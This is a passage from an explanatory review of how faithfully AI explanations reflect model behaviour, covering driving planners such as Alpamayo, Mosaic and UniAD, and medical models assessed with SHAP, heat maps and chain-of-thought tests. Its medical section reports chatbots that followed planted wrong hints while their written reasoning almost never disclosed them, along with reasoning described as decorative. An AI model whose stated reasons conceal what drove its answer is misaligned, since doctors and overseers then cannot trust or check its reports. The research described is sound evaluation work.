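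Peng and colleagues conclude that the old traffic inflated the scores of rule-based planners. This is plausible, because a car that never leaves the centre of its lane is easy to predict. But the hard set consists of scenarios that PDM-Closed handles badly, and the new traffic imitates human driving, which may favour planners trained to imitate it too. Changing the traffic changed both scores by seven or eight points, which is more than the gaps between most of the leading planners on the standard scenarios.

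### Cost maps and readable scoring

Designers can also make part of a learned planner readable. *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2026) lists interpretable cost maps among the responses to opaque end-to-end driving. A network gives every patch of road a cost for each of the next few seconds, and the planner adds up the costs along each candidate path and picks the path with the lowest total. Suppose the patch in front of the van has a cost of 9 and the others on the route have a cost of 1 each. Over four time steps, a path that crosses the patch in front of the van once totals 9 + 3 × 1 = 12, while one that stops short of it totals 4. The engineer can see that the car stopped because of that patch, but not whether the network gave it a high cost because of the woman or the van's shadow.

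Mosaic uses written rules to choose between planners. At each step, PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* both propose a path. The system rejects any path that it predicts will cause an at-fault collision within two seconds, and makes an emergency stop if it rejects both. It scores the remaining paths with a formula:

score = collision × road × direction × progress gate × performance

The first three terms are 1 for a path that hits nothing, stays on the road and keeps to the correct side, and they fall towards zero as violations get worse. The progress gate penalises standing still. Performance is a weighted average in which time to collision has a weight of 7, progress 5 and comfort 2.

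Suppose the car can either slow down for the woman or steer around her at full speed, and both paths get 1 for the first four terms and for comfort. The slower path gets 0.8 for progress and 1 for time to collision, so its score is (7 × 1 + 5 × 0.8 + 2 × 1) / 14 = 0.93. The faster path gets 1 for progress but only 0.7 for time to collision, so its score is 0.85. The car takes the slower path because of its better time to collision, and the log shows this.

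Mosaic had 16 at-fault collisions in the 1,118 scenarios, compared with 25 for each of its two planners alone. Readability and performance improved together because the same explicit check that rejects dangerous paths also records why it rejected them. These reasons explain only the choice between the paths, not why FlowDrive* proposed the one it did.

### Replacing only the planner

Most comparisons between driving systems change the perception and the planner at once. Look kept UniAD's perception fixed and replaced only its learned planner, testing 16 textbook planners that use UniAD's readable outputs and no detailed map. The tests ran in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets, inserts extra cars and renders realistic camera images. HUGSIM's score multiplies the share of the route completed by an average for safety and comfort.

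UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 out of 100, and the best of the 16 textbook planners scored 41.8. That planner first searches for a drivable path around stationary obstacles, then adjusts steering and speed to minimise a cost function with named parts, such as closeness to other vehicles. Nine of the textbook planners beat UniAD's planner and seven did worse, and the average score of the 16 was about 33.5. An interpretable planner therefore isn't automatically better, but the best one's lead is about seven times its standard error, which is too large to explain by chance, even after selecting the best of 16.

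The textbook planner did best where its rules fit the situation. When a stationary car was in the way, UniAD's planner hit it in 31 of 80 scenarios and the textbook planner in 13. When another car steered straight at the self-driving car, the textbook planner had no advantage, because it relied on UniAD's forecasts, which didn't anticipate the turn.

Replacing the planner also helped to locate faults. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so the fault was in the learned planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the test can't separate bad perception from bad planning. This comparison was possible only because UniAD has outputs that another planner can use.

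These results come from one learned model that is now three years old. On the same scenarios, a newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9. Its perception also differs, so the comparison doesn't show whether it plans better than the textbook planner. HUGSIM also doesn't penalize driving in the oncoming lane, so getting around a stationary car is easier than it would be on a real street.

### Alpamayo and written reasons

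NVIDIA trained its VLA, Alpamayo-R1, to write reasons using 700,000 video segments, each labelled with a "Chain of Causation". Each label names at most one decision about speed and one about steering, from a fixed list that includes yielding, following the vehicle ahead and moving over within the lane. It then gives the causes, which must be visible before the decision. For the scene with the van, a label might be "Yield to the pedestrian entering the lane from behind the parked van". The rules are meant to exclude vague advice to be careful and causes that the labeller knows only from later in the video.

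In the paper's experiments, the model used only two front cameras. After the model writes the reason, a second network starts with random values for acceleration and steering and refines them into a path in ten steps.

To measure the effect of the reasons, *Alpamayo-R1* compares the model with a version trained on the same videos to produce only paths. Both drove through 75 difficult 20-second scenes in NVIDIA's simulator, AlpaSim, with replayed traffic:

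| Measure | Path only | Reason and path |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes where the car left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Scenes with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Kilometres between such events | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |

The paper's summary describes these results as a 35% reduction in leaving the road and a 25% reduction in close encounters. The reduction in leaving the road is reasonable evidence of better driving, though it amounts to only four or five scenes. The reduction in close encounters amounts to about one scene and is well within the margin of error. The two versions scored about the same, at 0.86 and 0.87 km, when the distance measure excluded close encounters that weren't the car's fault.

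An open-loop test on difficult recordings suggests where the gain comes from. Each model proposed six paths, and the error of the closest one was 0.99 m without reasons and 0.87 m with them. A third version, trained to output short descriptions of the car's actions instead of full reasons, had an error of 0.93 m, so about half of the improvement didn't require explaining causes.

Better driving doesn't show that the planner's stated reasons are faithful. Learning to write about pedestrians may give the network better internal features for planning, so the path could improve even if it didn't depend on the sentence written for that scene.

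Written reasons also don't seem necessary for a good score. The camera-only end-to-end model in KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) has 68 million parameters and scored higher in AlpaSim than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, which have about 10 billion. The two projects used different training data and methods, so the result doesn't show that writing reasons makes driving worse.

The largest Alpamayo model, 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters, and NVIDIA released its weights in August 2026, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*. A model this large is hard to run in a car. NVIDIA's *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* (2026) describes the Alpamayo models as teachers that developers use to train the software in the vehicle. If developers train that software only on the teacher's paths, it will not give written reasons, even if the teacher gave good ones.

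### What simulation can't measure

Simulation is good for comparing planners in identical situations, including ones too dangerous to stage on a road. But nuPlan supplies the position of every object, so it can't test whether a car would notice a woman behind a van. Objects in nuPlan can also appear suddenly if the simulated car drives faster than the human did in the recording. HUGSIM does test perception, but the only road users it inserts are cars.

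A single score can hide a tradeoff between safety and progress. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) adds a layer that adjusts a learned planner's paths before the car follows them. On 36 test routes, the full version completed 22 and had 10 collisions. Without the term that rewards progress, collisions fell to 2, but the car completed only 15 routes and its overall score dropped by about ten points.

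Which planner appears safer can depend on how collisions are checked. In an open-loop test, one of Look's textbook planners had a lower collision rate than UniAD's planner under a strict check of the car's outline (0.14% against 0.53%). It had a higher rate under UniAD's own, coarser check (0.75% against 0.28%), mostly because that check misplaced the outline of a stationary car in two scenes.

### Why crash rates don't settle the question

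Crash rates on real roads avoid these problems, but they can't isolate the effect of interpretability, because commercial systems don't divide neatly into readable and unreadable ones. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, by Jiang, Huang and colleagues, describes networks whose shared layers feed separate outputs for detection, motion prediction and planning, and says that the software at Tesla, Mobileye and NVIDIA is built on similar designs. It also describes EMMA, a large vision-language-action model trained on Waymo's driving data that detects objects and plans. These descriptions don't show how much the planned path depends on the readable outputs, and a research model may differ a lot from the software in a working taxi.

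Companies' cars also differ in their sensors, maps, cities and speeds, and in whether a person sits ready to take over. If one company's cars crash less often, any of these differences could be the reason. A fair test would compare two planners in otherwise identical cars on the same roads, as Look did in simulation.

Such a test would take a huge amount of driving, because serious crashes are rare. Suppose cars with one planner have 1.0 injury crashes per million kilometres and cars with the other have 1.2. Each group would have to drive more than 400 million kilometres for the test to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Both planners would probably be out of date before the test ended.

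## Tests of whether medical explanations match the model

Post-hoc explanations of medical models are often only partly faithful. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared four attribution methods, and the best one reproduced about 80% of the variation in the black-box models' predictions. A chatbot's written reasons can leave out the main cause of its answer. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, added misleading hints to medical exam questions. The hints changed most of the answers, but two of the three chatbots almost never mentioned the hints.

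Researchers test an explanation by changing something, such as the network's weights or a fact about the patient, and checking whether the explanation changes as it should. They do this because nobody has the correct explanation of a black box's output to compare against. These tests need no human users and can cover thousands of cases.

### Shapley values

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is probably the most widely used attribution method for patient records. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. In medicine, the members are facts about a patient, and the winnings are the difference between the patient's predicted risk and the average risk. The credit for input j is

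φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here p is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out j. v(S) is the model's average prediction when only the inputs in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in that prediction from adding j. The fraction is the share of all orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j. The Shapley value of j is therefore the average effect of adding j, over every order of the inputs.

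Take the patient from Padmanabhan and colleagues whose risk is 15% when the average is 10%. The credits were two points for age, four for blood pressure and minus one for medication. Suppose the model's average prediction is 11% with only age known, 13% with only blood pressure and 9% with only medication. With two facts known, it is 16% for age and blood pressure, 10% for age and medication, and 12% for blood pressure and medication. These invented predictions produce the same credits:

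| Order of adding the facts | Age | Blood pressure | Medication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, blood pressure, medication | +1 | +5 | −1 |
| Age, medication, blood pressure | +1 | +5 | −1 |
| Blood pressure, age, medication | +3 | +3 | −1 |
| Blood pressure, medication, age | +3 | +3 | −1 |
| Medication, age, blood pressure | +1 | +5 | −1 |
| Medication, blood pressure, age | +3 | +3 | −1 |
| **Average** | **+2** | **+4** | **−1** |

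Age and blood pressure together add two points more than the sum of their separate effects. SHAP splits those two points equally between them, so a doctor looking at the chart can't see that the combination matters.

The usual version of SHAP leaves out an input by filling in values from other patients and averaging the predictions. This can produce combinations that almost never occur, such as a very old woman with a child's heart rate, and the model's predictions for them may be meaningless. The number of possible groups of inputs doubles with each added input. The 46 inputs in the pneumonia data form about 70 trillion groups, so software has to use sampling or shortcuts based on the model's structure. Padmanabhan and colleagues add that the credit assigned to each input can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary, who are often the ones a doctor is least sure about.

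The credits always add up to the difference between the patient's risk and the average, but this doesn't show that they are right. An explanation that gave all five points to age would add up too.

### Disagreement about the same patient

Selbæk and Hammer cite a finding by Krishna and colleagues that attribution methods routinely disagree about which inputs drove a prediction. The example above shows how methods can disagree even when all of them are correct, because each measures something slightly different. One method could remove one fact at a time from the complete record, which gives age three points and blood pressure five. Another could start from the average and add one fact at a time, which gives them one and three. SHAP gives them two and four.

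LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), another popular method, makes many altered copies of a patient and runs the model on them. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, counting the most similar copies most, so it describes how the model behaves near that patient. If predicted risk jumps at age 65 and the patient is 80, small changes to her age have no effect. LIME may therefore give age little importance, while SHAP may give it a lot because she is older than the average patient.

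A doctor who sees two conflicting charts for the same model can't tell whether one is wrong or whether they measure different things. Poiret and colleagues' finding that attributions varied when there was little training data is a separate problem, because they compared different models.

### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

Selbæk and Hammer reason that if an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, it should be possible to predict the model's output from the explanation alone. Their test works like this:

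1. They turn each explanation into one curve per input. For SHAP and LIME, they average the credits of cases with similar values of that input.
2. For a new case, they read a value off each curve and add the values up, as in a GAM.
3. They compare the total with the black box's own prediction.

Apart from an overall starting level, they fit nothing in the second step, so a clever learner can't repair a bad explanation.

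They also tested partial dependence and accumulated local effects, two methods that produce curves directly. A partial dependence curve for age shows the average prediction if every patient were 40, then if every patient were 41, and so on. Accumulated local effects add up the changes within narrow age ranges, which avoids most of the impossible patients. The study used four kinds of black box and 13 datasets, of which only three were medical (breast cancer, diabetes and heart disease):

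| Predictor | Share of black box's variation reproduced | AUC for the real outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | – | 0.917 |
| GAM fitted to the data | – | 0.900 |
| SHAP | 0.80 | 0.895 |
| Partial dependence | 0.70 | 0.890 |
| Linear model | – | 0.883 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.71 | 0.870 |
| LIME | 0.54 | 0.845 |

When the researchers shuffled the values along each SHAP curve, SHAP's score in the first column fell from 0.80 to −0.42, which is worse than predicting the average every time. The test therefore responds to what an explanation contains.

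Selbæk and Hammer think these results lean against Rudin's position. A hospital that keeps the black box gets an AUC of 0.917 instead of 0.900, and the SHAP curves recover nearly as much about the outcome as the GAM does. This is a reasonable argument for black boxes with explanations, and it adds measurements to a debate that has had few. However, the black box's higher AUC comes from combinations of inputs. Each SHAP curve shows only one input, so the curves leave out the part of the model that justified choosing it over the GAM.

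The lead may also be overstated, because the GAM in this study used splines and had no two-input terms, and a model of that kind was clearly less accurate than the boosted GA2M on the pneumonia data. The explanations look better in the AUC column than in the first column, but a plain linear model reached an AUC of 0.883, so most of the AUC comes from simple patterns that almost any summary would include.

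The test averages over many cases, whereas a doctor sees the credits for one patient. Errors in individual charts could cancel out in the averaged curves.

How well the curves summarize a model depends on how closely its inputs are related. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the inputs are independent, adding up partial dependence curves gives the best possible summary with one curve per input. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.85 between inputs, those curves reproduced 89% of the variation in boosted trees' predictions but only 54% for a neural network. The researchers suspect, but didn't test, that the network gives erratic predictions for input combinations absent from its training data. Hospital records contain many related inputs, such as age and kidney function, so curves that describe one model well may describe another poorly.

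They also tested published scores for explanation quality by deliberately damaging explanations and recording how often each score rated the original higher. Faithfulness correlation, which replaces groups of inputs with average values and checks whether the output changes as the credits imply, did so 98% of the time, about the same as their own test (97%). Two scores that reward explanations for concentrating on a few inputs did so only about a third of the time. Infidelity, a score that makes small changes to the inputs, worked well when the damage was heavy noise but usually rated shuffled curves above the real ones. A good score reported in a paper may therefore be very weak evidence that its explanations match the model.

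### How a heat map is made

A basic heat map for an X-ray takes three steps:

1. The network processes the image and produces a score S for a finding such as pneumonia.
2. Software works backwards through the network's layers to calculate the gradient ∂S/∂x for every pixel x, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel became brighter.
3. It colours the pixels with the largest gradients.

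If making a pixel brighter by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, the gradient is 2. Maps of these gradients tend to look speckled. They can also miss important regions, because once a network is very confident, small changes to the pixels barely affect its score.

Other methods are meant to fix these problems. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients over a series of images, from a blank one to the real one, and multiplies the result by each pixel's difference from the blank image. Grad-CAM uses the coarse grid of features in one of the network's last layers instead of the pixels, so it produces a smooth blob. Guided backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network and produces sharp, detailed pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the outputs of Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation together.

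### Early tests of heat maps

The best-known tests of heat maps are several years old and used now-dated networks, but many of the methods are still in use. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back toward the input. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a faithful heat map should change completely.

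The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network was randomized, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same even when the whole network was random. For integrated gradients, a numerical comparison that counted whether each pixel raised or lowered the score showed that the map stopped resembling the original almost as soon as the top layers were random. But the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible, so a viewer could easily have thought the map was fine.

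In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorised the wrong labels and did no better than guessing on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. Its maps looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. A radiologist could find such a map convincing because it traces the edges of a real lesion, whether or not the network used the lesion.

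The result depends partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed the test. A photograph of a single bird may be too easy, because any sensible map has to highlight the bird. Passing is also weak evidence, since it shows that a map depends on the network but not that it does so in the right way.

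*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven kinds of heat map on actual X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to show how well people agree. The researchers measured overlap, the area marked by both divided by the area marked by either. If a radiologist outlines 100 pixels and the heat map marks 200, with 50 in common, the overlap is 50/250, or 0.2. The researchers also measured how often the hottest point on the map fell inside the radiologists' outline.

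Grad-CAM generally did best, but its overlap averaged about a quarter lower than the second group of radiologists'. Its hottest point fell inside the outline 29% less often than the point these radiologists chose. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. For lung lesions, overlap was 76% lower. For consolidation (areas of lung filled with fluid or other material), the heat map did better than the radiologists.

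The network was excellent at detecting tubes, wires and other support devices, with an AUC of 0.97, but the heat map's hottest point was on the device only 36% of the time. Saporta and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell whether the heat map misrepresented the network or the network recognised these patients by something other than the device, such as the way they were lying. In the second case, a faithful heat map should miss the device. The study therefore shows that doctors can't rely on heat maps to locate disease, but it can't show how often the maps misrepresent the network.

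### Finding shortcuts in COVID-19 models

Imperfect heat maps can still help developers find faults. Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way. Their 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single US hospital, so the networks could use any difference between the sources, such as the style of the lettering, to tell positive images from negative ones. The networks lost half their performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

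Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the letter that marks the patient's left or right side, as well as arrows and the edges of the image. To test whether the letters mattered, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received the positive X-ray's marker and fell for the other. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbones to the top of the image, which imitated how patients were positioned in the positive images, also raised the predicted odds.

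Swapping the markers provided good evidence because the conclusion doesn't depend on the heat maps being faithful. The maps only suggested what to test. By comparison, *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports heat maps that highlighted monitor wires, breathing tubes and written labels. Those maps suggest that the network may have used shortcuts, but establishing this would require a similar experiment.

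DeGrave and colleagues also found that testing at other hospitals isn't enough to catch shortcuts. Networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If either is related to COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, a network that relies on it will look accurate at both.

A suspicious heat map is much less useful to a doctor than to a developer. The developer can investigate it using the model and thousands of images, which a doctor with one patient and a few minutes usually can't do.

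### Whether language models' reasons match their answers

Language models often write out their reasoning before giving an answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. As *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out, this reasoning can be complete and medically correct even when it didn't cause the answer. To test whether it did, researchers have to change something and run the model again.

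Afolabi and colleagues did this with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions from a medical exam dataset. In the clearest test, they added a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct:

| Chatbot | Accuracy without hint | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 51% |
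| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

The researchers knew that the hint had changed most of these answers, because they had the answers without it. An explanation that cites only symptoms and test results therefore leaves out the main cause. The researchers used text patterns to search for mentions of the hint. This could have missed subtle mentions, but that is unlikely to explain rates near zero. Real cases rarely include a hint about which option is correct, though a referral letter with a wrong diagnosis might have a similar effect.

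In another of their tests, each step in the chatbots' reasoning had to quote evidence from the question. The researchers blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked again, and only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. This result is harder to interpret, because either the quoted evidence didn't matter or the remaining evidence may have been enough to support the same answer. For example, a doctor who diagnosed pneumonia from a fever, a cough and a shadow on the lung would still make that diagnosis without one of them.

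Afolabi and colleagues also report that deleting evidence corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong, and they take this as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. The comparison is weak because each chatbot had only 8 to 14 wrong answers to correct. Overall accuracy fell slightly for all three chatbots when evidence was missing, as expected if they were using it.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, ran a much larger test with 14 models and about 364,000 answers. They changed medically important words in exam questions, such as "mild" to "severe" or "reports fever" to "does not report fever", and also changed patients' age or sex. In one case, they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form, but the model still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer.

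The reasoning text was available for 11 open models. Their average results imply the following split:

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning didn't mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |
| Reasoning mentioned the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |

Keeping the original answer, as the model did in the largest group, was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible for 98.5% of them. The reasoning might also have taken the new fact into account without repeating it. The right-hand column is more worrying because when the edit did change the answer, the reasoning mentioned the edit only about 15% of the time. A doctor reading it would usually not have learned what made the difference. Both clinicians judged 10 of 75 changed answers harmful, including one that classed a patient with apparent sepsis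 as non-urgent after a change of age or sex.

Xu and colleagues then deleted, replaced or reordered steps in the models' reasoning and let the models continue from there. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points for 11 of the 14 models. They also compared answers with and without written reasoning for nine of the open models, and the reasoning didn't make the typical model more accurate.

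They call such reasoning decorative, meaning that it doesn't drive the answer. This is a weaker claim than calling it unfaithful, because decorative reasoning could still correctly describe how the model reached its answer, and it could help a doctor check that answer. The open models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the questions were multiple-choice. A model that has memorised an exam answer doesn't need to reason about it, so written reasoning may matter more for a long, unfamiliar case. *A rubric landscape* identifies the lack of tests on free-text answers and on patients followed over time as the main gap.

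Editing the reasoning can also mislead researchers into thinking that a model relies on it. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) warns that a model for medical images and text may change its answer to follow whatever text it receives. If a researcher inserts "the left lung has collapsed" and the diagnosis changes, the model may be following the inserted sentence, as the chatbots followed the hints. The change wouldn't show that the model normally relies on its own reasoning.

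All of these tests compare a model's inputs with its outputs. Measuring the activity inside the network while it produces a diagnosis is more direct. Afolabi and colleagues couldn't do this with commercial chatbots and recommend studying open models, whose internal activity researchers can record. Xu and colleagues had open models but tested only their text, so neither study shows what the networks computed instead of following the reasoning they gave.

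### Why a faithful explanation may not help

Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that an explanation could score well on their test but spread its information over forty inputs, too many for any doctor to use. A faithful heat map may also highlight a collection of fluid that the radiologist has already seen.

The explanations that are easiest to follow may not be the most accurate. Afolabi and colleagues had five doctors and ten laypeople rate chatbot answers to 30 health questions from an online forum. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when doctors rated them more accurate and complete. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

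Claude mentioned the wrong hint about half the time but followed it no less often than ChatGPT did. Even when Claude discloses that it chose an answer because of a hint, a doctor still has to notice the disclosure, doubt the hint and find the right diagnosis herself. Measuring how often doctors manage this would require experiments with doctors.

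## Tests of whether a driving model's reasons match its driving

The reasons that driving models write are often incomplete or wrong, and the planned path doesn't always match them. In some models, the written reasons do influence the path. When researchers rewrote the reasons of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 to give a different decision, the path moved, but only about a fifth as far as when they blanked out the cameras.

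Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s behind a cyclist, and its vision-language-action model writes "Slow down for the cyclist ahead" and then plans a path. Researchers can test three things:

1. **Is the sentence true of the scene?** They check the images, or labels for the images, to see whether there is a cyclist in the car's way.
2. **Does the path agree with the sentence?** They calculate the speed along the path. If it falls to 6 m/s, the path agrees, and if it stays at 10 m/s, it doesn't.
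3. **Did the sentence influence the path?** They replace it with "Keep speed since the lane is clear", leave the images alone and have the model plan again. They can also erase the cyclist from the images and rerun the whole model.

Suppose a traffic light beyond the cyclist has just turned red. The cyclist is there and the car slows down, so the sentence passes the first two tests. But if the car slows just as much after researchers erase the cyclist, it was probably slowing for the light.

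Erasing the cyclist can also give a different result from rewriting the sentence. If the path changes only when he is erased, the model responded to him directly through the images. The sentence then names a real cause of the braking, but the car would have braked whatever the sentence was.

### Whether the reason fits the scene

Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, ran Alpamayo-R1 three times on each of 100 recorded clips. They searched the model's reasons for keywords and compared the keywords with automatic labels for cars, people, trailers and trams. Their main result, a faithfulness score of 42.5%, is the average of 35.3% for how well the objects in the reason matched those in the scene and 49.6% for whether the path carried out the stated action.

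The score for objects is low partly because it penalises omissions. It is the number of objects in both the reason and the scene, divided by the number in either. If a reason mentions the car in front, and the labels show that car and a pedestrian, the score is 1/2. The researchers counted pedestrians up to 30 m ahead or behind and 15 m to either side, and the model's reasons left out pedestrians in 94 of 282 runs. But *Alpamayo-R1* describes reasons that give the causes of a decision, so leaving out someone on the pavement behind the car may be correct. Invented objects are a clearer fault, and the researchers found them in about 9% of runs.

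*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts what is visible in a driving scene into three groups. A green light is active if it is the reason the car is moving. A pedestrian waiting at the crossing is dormant, since she would matter if she stepped out. A parked car that can't affect the drive is a distractor. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted these labels, and human reviewers had to edit them in 46% of the 3,189 scenes.

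The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the benchmark's questions about causes correctly, and four did worse than guessing. Models that answered more questions correctly were no better at predicting how the path should change when the scene changed. The models were answering set questions, however, and might do better or worse when writing reasons while driving.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, used Claude Opus 5 to judge 730 reasons from the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 against the camera images. It judged 75.9% of them correct, meaning that the images supported the reason's claims and the proposed action was appropriate. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged 67.8% correct on a sample of 100 scenes. The researchers had picked scenes where Alpamayo contradicted itself across repeated attempts, so its reasons may be more accurate in ordinary driving.

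The gap between 35% and 76% is weak evidence of how much Alpamayo improved between versions, because the second standard doesn't require the model's stated reason to include every nearby object.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) avoided much of this ambiguity in *VLADriveBench* by building simulated scenes with exactly one thing to react to. Three language models labelled each reason by majority vote, and people who checked 200 samples agreed almost perfectly with the labels. When a pedestrian stood in the lane, Alpamayo 1.5 mentioned the pedestrian 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the distance. ORION, another open model, did so only 25% of the time at 10 to 20 metres. Close to a red light, ORION gave the right colour in only 54% of the reasons that mentioned the light. ORION had an advantage in this comparison because it learned to drive in this simulator, whereas Alpamayo learned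 from real footage.

### Whether the path carries out the reason

When Alpamayo-R1 wrote that it would stop, the car kept moving in 37.9% of cases, according to Mayumu and colleagues. They counted a stop only if the car's speed was below 0.5 m/s at the end of the 6.4-second path. A car that brakes gently from 15 m/s, losing 2 m/s every second, would still be moving at 2.2 m/s by then, so some of these failures may be stops the car had begun but not finished.

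The same study reports an average agreement of 48.3% between reasons and paths. Its figures for individual actions are all higher, at 62% for stopping, 69% for slowing down, and 100% for keeping in lane and for small sideways moves. The average must depend heavily on other actions, or on how the researchers scored reasons without a clear action.

Timing also complicates the comparison. In Uber's tests, Alpamayo 1.5's text and path agreed only 47% of the time when the car was close to a crossing pedestrian. The car had often slowed to a crawl early, while the text still called for slowing down. A passenger would probably not see this as a contradiction. ORION's agreement was between 74% and 100% in every type of scene.

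Studies disagree about whether steering matches a model's stated reasons. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated direction, left or right, with the direction the car took. The two matched in 187 of 202 scenes for AutoVLA, which generates its reason and path as one sequence. They matched in only 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, no better than chance. But Mayumu and colleagues found perfect agreement for Alpamayo-R1's small sideways moves.

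The studies may conflict because they measured direction differently. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by the side on which the path ended. If a car moves half a metre left to pass a cyclist while the road bends right, this method would count the move as rightward, because the car still ends up well to the right of where it was pointing. Mayumu and colleagues give a formula for turns but not for small sideways moves, so their perfect score may reflect a lenient rule. Measuring the car's position within its lane would be a better test.

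Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Say the Same, Act Differently*, measured how much an Alpamayo reason reveals about the path. They gave only the reason to a separate language model, which predicted whether the car would stop by the end of the path. It was right for 84.3% of 1,181 clips, but always predicting that the car wouldn't stop would have been right for 75.5%.

The main problem was that the reasons were vague. The 1,181 clips had only 258 different reasons, and 36.9% of clips shared a reason with a clip that had the opposite outcome. The most common reason, about keeping distance from the vehicle ahead, appeared with paths from 10 to 208 metres long. A reason that fits such different paths can match the driving without helping a passenger understand it much.

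### Whether the reason influences the path

An early study, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), suggested that written reasons have little influence on planning. Removing the reasoning barely changed planning scores, whereas removing information about the route and the car's own motion lowered them a lot. The paper proposed that reasoning is a by-product of training. Manalu and colleagues object that this work compared models trained with and without reasoning. To find out whether a given model uses its reasoning, researchers have to edit that model's reasoning.

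They did this with four models. Because any new wording might disturb a model, they measured how much further the path moved than it did after a paraphrase with the same meaning. They also blanked out the cameras to see how far the path could move. The table gives the average change in metres:

| Model | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
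| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing text than to a different decision. For ORION, a rewritten decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. Both Alpamayo models responded more to the change in meaning. (ORION's row comes from a different set of recordings.)

Uber's researchers also found that inserting text changed ORION's driving, apparently regardless of what the text meant. They took a reason that ORION had written while braking and inserted it when the road was empty, which shortened the planned path by an average of 0.44 m. Shuffling the words into nonsense shortened it by 0.43 m, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 m.

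When researchers inserted a reason about a pedestrian who wasn't there into Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning, the first two seconds of its planned path became 0.35 m shorter. Inserting an instruction to accelerate made them 0.08 m longer. When they kept inserting a reason about a non-existent car, the simulated vehicle had travelled 20 m less after six seconds. As a control, they reinserted the model's own reasons, and the planned paths did not change at all.

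ORION's text and path agreed more often than Alpamayo's, yet the meaning of ORION's text had no detectable influence on its path. The same images probably influenced the text and the path separately. High agreement between the two is therefore not evidence that a model acts on its stated reasons.

Nguyen and colleagues call Alpamayo 1.5's reasons strongly causal, while Manalu and colleagues call the link between its reasons and its driving weak. These findings are compatible because the first team tested whether the effect was clearly different from zero, and the second compared it with the effect of losing the cameras. Uber's researchers also say the effects they measured are probably upper bounds, because unfamiliar simulated images may make Alpamayo rely more on text.

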